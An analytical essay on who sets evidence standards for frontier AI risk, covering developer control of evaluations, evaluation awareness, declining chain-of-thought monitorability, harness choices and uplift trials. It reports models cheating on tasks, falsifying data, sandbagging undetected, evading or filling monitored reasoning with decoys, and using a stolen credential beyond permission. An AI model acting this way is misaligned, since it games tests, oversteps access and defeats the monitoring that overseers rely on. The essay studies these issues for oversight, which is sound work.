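# Who sets the standards of evidence for AI risk, and what part developers play in evaluation

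## What does it mean to set a standard of evidence for AI risk?

A standard of evidence for AI risk is a rule that sets what someone must show about an AI model, and how convincingly, before a company trains the model further, uses it or sells access to it. Other industries have such rules, but often adopted them late. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the United States made pre-market approval of medicines compulsory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed over 100 people.

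The companies that build the most capable AI models write most of the rules for them. These companies, known as frontier developers, train general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability, and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), they largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations with a stake in independent evaluation, but the commitments that the companies signed in 2024 support their account.

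### Three decisions

A company that announces "our model passed its safety tests" has taken three decisions, and it is easy to hear only one.

Whoever sets a standard of evidence for AI risk decides which dangers to test for. If nobody tests for a danger, there are no bad results to report, which can look like safety from the outside. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments up to December 2025 and found that most examined what models can do and, increasingly, how they tend to behave, while few examined how the company itself manages risk.

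Whoever sets a standard of evidence also decides how much evidence is enough. Two people can accept the same test result and still disagree about whether it is enough, because one worries about releasing a dangerous model and the other about holding back a harmless and useful one. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) recommends that evaluators state the range of acceptable results before they run a test, so that they can't adjust the pass mark to fit the score.

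It has also decided that its safeguards are adequate. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering misuse, limiting access or monitoring users. Suppose a filter stops 98 of every 100 harmful requests. Measurement can establish that rate, but whether society should accept the other two depends on how bad the harm would be, what the model is good for and who bears the loss. Official guidance tends to leave this question unanswered. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, lists what an audit should cover, including whether the system has reduced risks "to a sufficient degree", in the view of independent evaluators or by appropriate benchmarks. The agency did not specify how much reduction is sufficient or who picks the benchmark.

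It matters to keep these decisions separate because expertise in one doesn't qualify someone to make the others. A virologist can judge whether a test question captures real laboratory skill, but she has no special standing to decide how much risk of an epidemic the public should accept. Kalkar and colleagues similarly propose that lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent checking, and that outside evaluators apply them without deciding for themselves which risks call for regulation.

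### One model, from threat to release

An invented case shows where the decisions fall. Calder, a made-up frontier developer, has just trained a model named Tern.

**Threat.** Calder's safety team begins with a scenario in which a person with an undergraduate degree in biology uses Tern to grow and spread a dangerous virus. The team chooses this scenario over others, and outsiders can rarely check that choice. Brundage and colleagues report that companies and evaluators usually don't publish their threat models in any substantive detail. For biological and chemical weapons, developers withhold some details on purpose to prevent misuse.

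Next, Calder sets a **capability threshold**, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Tern crosses the threshold if it gives such a person "substantial uplift". Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Calder publishes this rule in its safety framework, the policy that sets out a developer's thresholds, its tests and the safeguards that follow from the results. Calder may have asked a government or a few academics for advice, but its managers choose the word "substantial" and decide whether to put a number on it.

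**Test.** It would be unethical to ask novices to make a virus, so Calder recruits 60 volunteers to plan a related but harmless laboratory procedure, 30 with Tern and 30 with an ordinary search engine. This is an evaluation, a test or analysis that measures a property of a model, of a system built on it, or of the organisation that runs it. Calder chooses the task, the volunteers and how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, extra tools, repeated tries or further training. A sound plan is produced by 14 of the volunteers with Tern and 9 of those with the search engine.

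**Inference.** Someone now has to interpret the result of 14 against 9. The gap is 17 percentage points, but with groups this small the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +41. The result is consistent with a model that gives no help and with one that more than doubles the success rate. Tern would be released if Calder's standard requires proof of danger before it adds safeguards, but not if the standard requires proof of safety. The release therefore depends on which standard Calder applies, and the trial cannot settle which one is right.

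Producing a harmless plan on paper is also different from producing a virus in a lab. A developer can explain how it reasons from one to the other in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that safety cases built on evaluations rest on assumptions about what testing can reveal, which developers should state and defend. Calder's safety case would include the assumption that its volunteers resemble the people it is worried about.

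**Release.** As a precaution, Calder's managers treat Tern as over the threshold and add a filter for biology questions. They must then judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had signed by the end of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leave that judgement to the companies. Under the agreement, which AGORA archived as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Calder judges that they will, and releases Tern with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and its own safety judgements.

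So Calder made the decisions at all five steps. A government institute may have tested Tern early. Some laws now require developers to evaluate their models, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. But an outsider who wanted to test for a different threat, set a lower threshold or run a larger trial would mostly have had to persuade Calder.

### Who does the assessing

People in this field use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, as Bogen complains, so a modest exercise can pass for a stringent one. Brundage and colleagues offer clearer terms. In their usage, measuring Tern's uplift is evaluation. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, for instance that Calder's filter runs on every account. An assessment involves either or both. An audit is more demanding, because it systematically checks a developer's claims and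 practices from outside, against stated criteria and using non-public information.

Who carries out the evaluation matters just as much. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies audits by the auditor's contractual relationship with the developer. A first-party audit is done by the developer itself, a second-party audit by a firm the developer hires, and a third-party audit by an organisation with no contractual tie to the developer. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more broadly, for any body outside the company, even one the company pays. This broader sense is now common in writing on frontier models, so a "third-party" assessment described in a system card may be one the developer paid for.

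An unpaid evaluator is not necessarily independent of the developer. Outside evaluators usually gain access because a developer invites or commissions them, and Kalkar and colleagues observe that the company controls the terms either way. Bogen suggests asking instead whether the developer controls which systems outsiders may examine, what they may ask about them, and whether they may disclose what they find. These questions also matter for embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access close to that of employees. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such arrangements in September 2026.

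*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. In a 2025 exercise of the international network of government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing, translated data into Kiswahili and co-authored the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document records Kenya running a model. The paper distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure (computing power, data, funding and access to the model). Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who had authority over the design but not the infrastructure were at most partially independent. The sample is small, and the researchers scored the projects from documents, but anyone who tests a model hosted on its developer's servers depends on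 others for infrastructure in the same way.

### How developers came to write the first standards

Outsiders were testing frontier models before any company had published a safety framework. In 2023 ARC Evals, then part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined whether agents built on language models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. ARC Evals concluded that casual users of the tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude were highly unlikely to come close to building such an agent without fine-tuning (further training of the model), but that better prompts and supporting software would make the agents more capable. In July 2023 several companies voluntarily promised the US government that they would carry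 out internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) on subjects including biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, and publish a report with each significant new model (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). The government named the subjects but set no tests or pass marks. That September ARC Evals described how a company might fill this gap with a "responsible scaling policy", an early form of safety framework. In December, according to METR's own chronology, the group became the independent non-profit METR.

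According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, sixteen companies, from Amazon to China's Zhipu.ai, agreed in the Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The companies would set those thresholds, explain them and judge whether a model had crossed them. Home governments and outside evaluators would contribute "as appropriate", but the text that AGORA archived does not specify who decides what is appropriate. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies moved sooner, and an early-2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists at least eleven with published policies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's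 *Under the radar* (2024) describes the US and British safety institutes as testing models under voluntary commitments from the companies, though the EU's AI Act had by then made evaluation for "systemic risks" a legal duty.

### Four routes and four tests

Developers need not keep this role. An external auditor could check their claims, a regulator could set and enforce the standard, and independent researchers could gather evidence without the developer's permission. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers information, skills and conflicts of interest in discussing who should build an evaluation, which suggests three criteria for comparing these routes: access to the model and the company's records, expertise to interpret them, and independence from the developer's interests. A fourth is authority to act on a finding, such as by delaying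 a release or ordering a repair. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Where testing is voluntary, developers decide whether to fix the problems that testers find.

Developers are well placed to evaluate their own models in every respect except independence. They have the records and the staff, and they can halt a release immediately. NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluation was more mature than independent evaluation, but warned that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. Commercial pressure is the obvious reason, since the people who approve a model as safe are employed by a business that wants to release it.

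An auditor can be independent of the developer, though perhaps not very independent if the developer chooses and pays it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which draws on audits in other fields, warns that conflicts of interest can compromise an outside audit too. Auditors also have to negotiate access, and a developer can ignore their report unless a law or a contract attaches consequences to it.

Regulators can compel developers to cooperate if the law allows it, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists or keep up with the industry. They favour private auditors under public supervision. Several of the Brundage group work for organisations that assess AI companies, so their preference should be treated with some caution. Other industries' experience can also be read differently. In *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, Stein, Gandhi and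 colleagues (2024) treat the split between public and private evaluators as an open question and draw on nine existing regimes to answer it.

Researchers who work without a developer's permission choose their own questions and publish what they like, but they mostly have the same access as a paying customer. If they find something alarming, they can make it public and then have to wait for someone with more power to act.

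## Why do opacity and complexity put developers in charge of the evidence?

The usual argument for leaving developers in charge is that frontier models are opaque, and the company that built a model understands it better than anyone else. On this view, the company is best placed to produce evidence about the model's safety, and since few others can interpret that evidence, it should also decide how much is enough.

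Frontier models are opaque, but developers understand them less well than this argument assumes, and part of their advantage over outsiders comes from choosing to withhold information. Even a perfect understanding of a model wouldn't entitle a company to decide how much risk other people should bear.

In a 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three forms of opacity. Companies keep some systems secret. Most people lack the technical training to understand a system even if they can see its code. Some machine-learning systems are so complex that even specialists with full access can't follow how an input becomes an output. Burrell used examples such as spam filters, but her distinctions also fit frontier models. Each form of opacity needs a different remedy. A law can end secrecy, and a government can hire people who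 read code, but neither step would explain why a neural network behaves as it does.

Complexity is a problem for everyone, including the developer, but secrecy and a lack of technical literacy disadvantage only outsiders. A company that calls its model a black box blurs this difference, and its listeners may not realise that it could disclose some of the model's workings right away. *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning* (Lo, 2022) describes a common criticism that people in power can use a model's opacity to justify a biased result without exposing the technical workings to public scrutiny. A company could justify a safety judgement in the same way.

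### What developers know and withhold

A developer knows what data and how much computing power it used to train a model. It has logs of what people do with the model, and it may have stronger models that it hasn't released. It also keeps checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that depended on such records and could not have been made from the finished model alone. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being in a test 20% of the time early in training and 80% by the end.

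Companies publish little of this information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average developer scored 40 out of 100 for transparency, down from 58 the year before. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 index added new criteria and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Still, 40 is a low score. Companies were least open about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

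Access can remove this kind of advantage. In 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its September release. Apollo wanted to compare Astra's chain of thought with an earlier model's. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The obvious choice was Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo used the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. OpenAI had that access and compared Astra with Sol at length in the same document.

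This makes part of the argument for developers' authority circular. A company that keeps its records private can truthfully say that it knows its model best, but it would lose much of that advantage if it let someone else read them. This doesn't mean companies should publish everything. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, and they want auditors to see them privately.

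### What nobody knows

A developer can inspect every number in a neural network and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. The developer also can't reliably predict what a model will do in a new setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some failures may appear only in real-world use. Access to a company's files doesn't solve these problems, which weaken the company's own assurances as much as anyone else's.

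Elicitation is one reason insiders can be wrong. In the invented trial of Tern, more volunteers might have succeeded if Calder had taught them to write better prompts. Calder can improve the result in more ways than an outsider can, since it can retrain the model, but it can't be sure that it has reached the limit of what Tern can do.

Li and colleagues met this difficulty when measuring evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on one model, GPT-4.1, and used them on every model. Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model from a list of 20. They found that questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, so the fixed set had made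 some models look less aware than they were.

### When a model recognises a test

All 12 models could tell tests from real use well above chance when asked the better questions. Li and colleagues scored each transcript by the share of questions that a model answered with "evaluation". They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guessed would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

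The measure has its own flaws. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores on transcripts of real use came from which model had written the transcript, though this should have made no difference. They also measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and a model that can might never do so unprompted.

Researchers can look for signs that a model does use it by reading its chain of thought. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Astra's rates were higher. At high reasoning effort, Apollo found explicit awareness of the test in 41.1% of Astra's samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

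These rates affect how much we can conclude from a good result. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate roughly 200 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. Apollo, which had three days for its testing, said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given the model's awareness of being tested and the short testing period. Astra may be far more honest than Sol, or it may be better at noticing when its honesty is being tested, and OpenAI can't determine which from its own records.

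OpenAI tried to deal with the problem in one of its own tests. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and simulated how Astra and Sol would have continued them. Monitoring software flagged 34 serious misalignment cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore excluded every task in which either model expressed this awareness, and found that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is a sensible check, but Li and colleagues warn that written awareness is only a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

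A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to be switched on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute noted that if Astra attacks only targets it has correctly judged to be fake, the result is weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. The institute hadn't established whether Astra was attacking only those targets.

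*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that awareness comes in several forms with different effects on behaviour, so a single overall rate is a poor guide to safety. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, similarly argues that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. Apollo's 50.6% should therefore not be read as the share of its results that are worthless.

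Insiders disagree about how bad the situation is, or at least emphasise different parts of it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Mallen told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to serve a long-term goal. Both could be right, since Mallen is describing current models and Selsam is worried about how long anyone will be able to make that kind of claim.

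### When reasoning becomes harder to read

Reading a model's chain of thought seems to avoid some of these problems, since a person or another model can check it for signs of bad intentions. Researchers have never been sure how long this would keep working. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-authored a mid-2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

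OpenAI's evaluation of Astra illustrates why developers are in charge of the evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a decline in monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model did from the record it leaves, among the most important things to know about the launch. To measure it, OpenAI gave Astra a task, then showed its chain of thought to a second model and asked what Astra had done. Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's, mostly because Astra tended to write less and leave out the evidence that the second model needed.

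Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In one test, OpenAI asked models a trivia question and told them to think about anything except the question. Astra filled its chain of thought with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Among chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens, or pieces of words), Astra followed instructions like this one 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had trained the model and had every record of the training, but it didn't know why this happened and said it was still investigating.

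There are limits to how alarming this is. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside innocent-looking text. In another test, Astra tried to sabotage a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems. A monitor built for that exercise could see both Astra's actions and its reasoning, and caught it almost every time. But when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging, it could do so without detection. Actions alone are of little help in spotting sandbagging, because a deliberate failure can look just like an unintended one.

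The decline in monitorability also makes OpenAI's reported drop in misalignment harder to interpret. The company counted misalignment in the simulated coding tasks by having a monitor judge each model's chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, serious flags could have fallen from 73 to 34 partly because the monitor missed more. OpenAI asks readers to consider its alignment results alongside the limitations of monitoring, but it doesn't say how much of the improvement might be due to missed misalignment.

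Nobody outside the companies has set a minimum level of monitorability. OpenAI says it won't accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, and it has promised more details in the coming months. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts were also worried about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would copy and extend it until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, called on Pachocki for an industry-wide standard on monitorability, so even a prominent critic was asking a developer to take the lead.

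### Risks outside the model

The evidence so far has mostly concerned models, but how much harm a model can do depends on which tools it can use, which accounts it can open and which other models it can call. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission. A list of exam questions would not have revealed this behaviour, because Astra needed to be in a system where it could reach a credential.

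Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for testing one part of an arrangement and drawing conclusions about the whole. But testing the whole is harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that every step from a model to a system to a group of agents adds sources of variation to the result.

Outsiders can examine the AI systems that companies sell, but they seldom see the ones that companies use internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains how far the two can differ. A public chatbot refuses harmful requests and can't access the company's servers. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it edit experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Internal systems also don't generate the complaints, press coverage and independent research that public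 products do. Without these signals, regulators need information from the company to know what to ask about, but often only a regulator could compel the company to provide it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses Anthropic's Mythos model, which employees used widely in the later stages of its development. Anthropic's staff reported that the preview version made them four times as productive on average. If a model used this way were misaligned, it could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data for the next model. An outsider who tested only products already on sale would be too late to catch this.

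It is hard to say how carefully companies manage these systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers it plausible that they use advanced models internally with minimal scrutiny, but notes that there was no public evidence either way. OpenAI has since described its own practice in more detail. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, it introduced stricter isolation and monitoring. It also required models like Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and OpenAI chose those tests and decides what counts as a pass.

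### Expertise, speed and security

Developers still have a serious case for their role in evaluation, because they employ many of the people who understand these models best and independent experts are scarce. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for outside verification, estimates that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably had contact with the companies already.

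But an evaluation needs more expertise than knowledge of how a model works. Biologists are best able to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus, and many of them don't work for developers. Outsiders also think of tests that a developer might not. The UK institute built its hacking exercise for Astra after models had attacked real open-source projects.

Developers also have the advantage of speed. They can test a model every day while they train it, and Brundage and colleagues concede that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. But outsiders are often slow or superficial because companies give them so little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often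 needs at least 20.

Security is the most persuasive reason for keeping outsiders at a distance. A full description of a safeguard could help an attacker defeat it, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model might learn from it too. They also accept that news of a company's internal progress could push its rivals to go faster. These are good reasons not to publish the details, but much weaker reasons not to show them to a few people under strict conditions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries and give sensitive material to regulators and trusted third parties. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, which must be weighed against the value of the scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues admit that no such arrangement can stop an outsider from finding a company's practices alarming, but a company shouldn't be able to present its fear of embarrassment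 as a security concern.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further, arguing that evaluation by developers is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety", partly because companies have commercial reasons to release their models and partly because they test at fixed moments. It cites a report that attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations during 2025, which no test before release could have detected. The commercial pressure is real, but the attacks are weak evidence against developers in particular, because an outside auditor who tested those tools before release would have missed them too. A developer with access to usage logs might be the first to notice such attacks. Developers also publish findings that hurt them, as OpenAI did with Apollo's doubts about its tests.

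So developers will have to produce much of the evidence, whoever sets the standard for it. But the Astra release shows that producing the evidence is no reason to let them set the standard. OpenAI found that its new model was harder to monitor, and released it anyway because its alignment tests had gone well. Evaluation awareness makes those tests harder to trust, and some of them relied on the monitoring that had got worse. OpenAI's engineers were the right people to measure both effects, but their measurements couldn't settle whether the remaining doubt was small enough for a release.

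## How far can the choice of method change the finding?

Even if OpenAI had handed all its records on Astra to an outside panel, the panel would still have had to decide how to score a run in which the model cheated, what software to connect the model to, and how many clean runs were enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places such choices in the planning stage of risk management, when people decide how to measure success or failure and how much risk to accept. The findings can differ widely even when each choice is reasonable. Several cases from 2026 show by how much, because the people who took the measurements published results under more than one method.

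### Eleven hours or 270

METR measures how capable AI agents are with a number called the time horizon. It gives an agent about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records which ones the agent completes. It also measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve on which the chance of success, p, falls as the human time for a task, t, gets longer:

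p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the curve falls. According to the curve, a model with a horizon of 11 hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert 11 hours. People often misread the horizon as the length of time the model can work alone.

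In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
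|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Each approach has some merit. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which keeps the score tied to the skill the task is meant to test, but Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Discarding the runs avoids guessing whether it would have, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting the cheating runs as successes overstates Sol's engineering ability, although someone worried about agents breaking out of their limits may care more about what Sol got done than about whether it followed the rules.

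METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, rather than on the measurement it had set out to make.

Less obvious choices matter too. In March, METR (2026) reviewed its own statistics after a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks, but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the roughly 15% that are public. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

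In one experiment, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. The fitted curve no longer had to account for a few failures on easy tasks, so it fell more steeply and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried gave results inside the wide confidence intervals it already publishes. But people often quote the single figure without the interval, and in January one of the method's main authors complained that many of them overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

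METR, rather than OpenAI, decided how to score the cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of results for public models, links to the analysis code and raw data, so anyone can refit the curves. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether a particular run was cheating, because most of the tasks are private and METR's reviewers make the final decision on the runs that software and staff flag.

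### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed for its own models, which preserved Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew too long.

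Extra reasoning doesn't explain the gap between Astra's two scores. Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one, and the higher-scoring run cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this partly to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the history. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI added that its own products use the changed settings, which is a good argument for using them if the aim is to learn what customers will get.

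ARC Prize also has a good argument for a shared, minimal harness. It allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future human-level AI should be able to cope with it. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels each one.

Scores are sometimes repeated without their harness labels. OpenAI put the 99.9% figure on its launch page for Astra. Press coverage then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is eight times Sol's score, while the headlines implied nearly thirteen times.

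A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good publicity for the developer. Tests of hacking or biology also need a harness, but a high score on one of them may push a model over a capability threshold and oblige the company to add safeguards, so a weak harness that lowers the score would suit the company. I don't mean that developers choose weak harnesses on purpose, since OpenAI says that generic harnesses have surprised it with low scores before.

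ARC Prize chose both harnesses and ran both tests. Its testing code is open and anyone can play the 25 public games, but these scores come from a set that it doesn't fully publish. Even ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

### "No uplift shown" and "uplift not ruled out"

The invented trial of Tern tested only written plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models, without the usual misuse filters, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks used harmless materials but followed the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

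Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome as the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

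The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

To get more out of the data, the researchers then used a statistical model that pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial and say so.

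Two readers can describe the trial's data correctly and still reach different conclusions. One can conclude that the trial showed no uplift, because the main outcome was slightly worse with AI, and analyses devised afterwards deserve less trust since researchers can keep trying new ones until one shows an effect. The other can conclude that the trial didn't rule uplift out, because nine successes are too few to exclude a large effect and the pooled estimate suggests a benefit. They disagree about what to assume while the evidence is weak, and therefore about who should bear the burden of proof.

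The finding also depends on which participants are counted. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. The P value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if AI made no difference, was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05 for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the P value was 0.025. The researchers had planned both analyses, so a company could truthfully report that AI brought no significant improvement in any task, while a critic could just as truthfully cite the second analysis to report a significant improvement in cell growing.

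Hong and colleagues made these choices with some industry involvement. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of the funders, and staff at several developers helped with the design, though the funders had no authority over it. Outsiders can read the registered plans and the analysis code to see which analyses came first. Repeating the experiment would be much harder, and it would provide evidence about newer models only if the researchers used them. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case.

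### What 300 clean runs can establish

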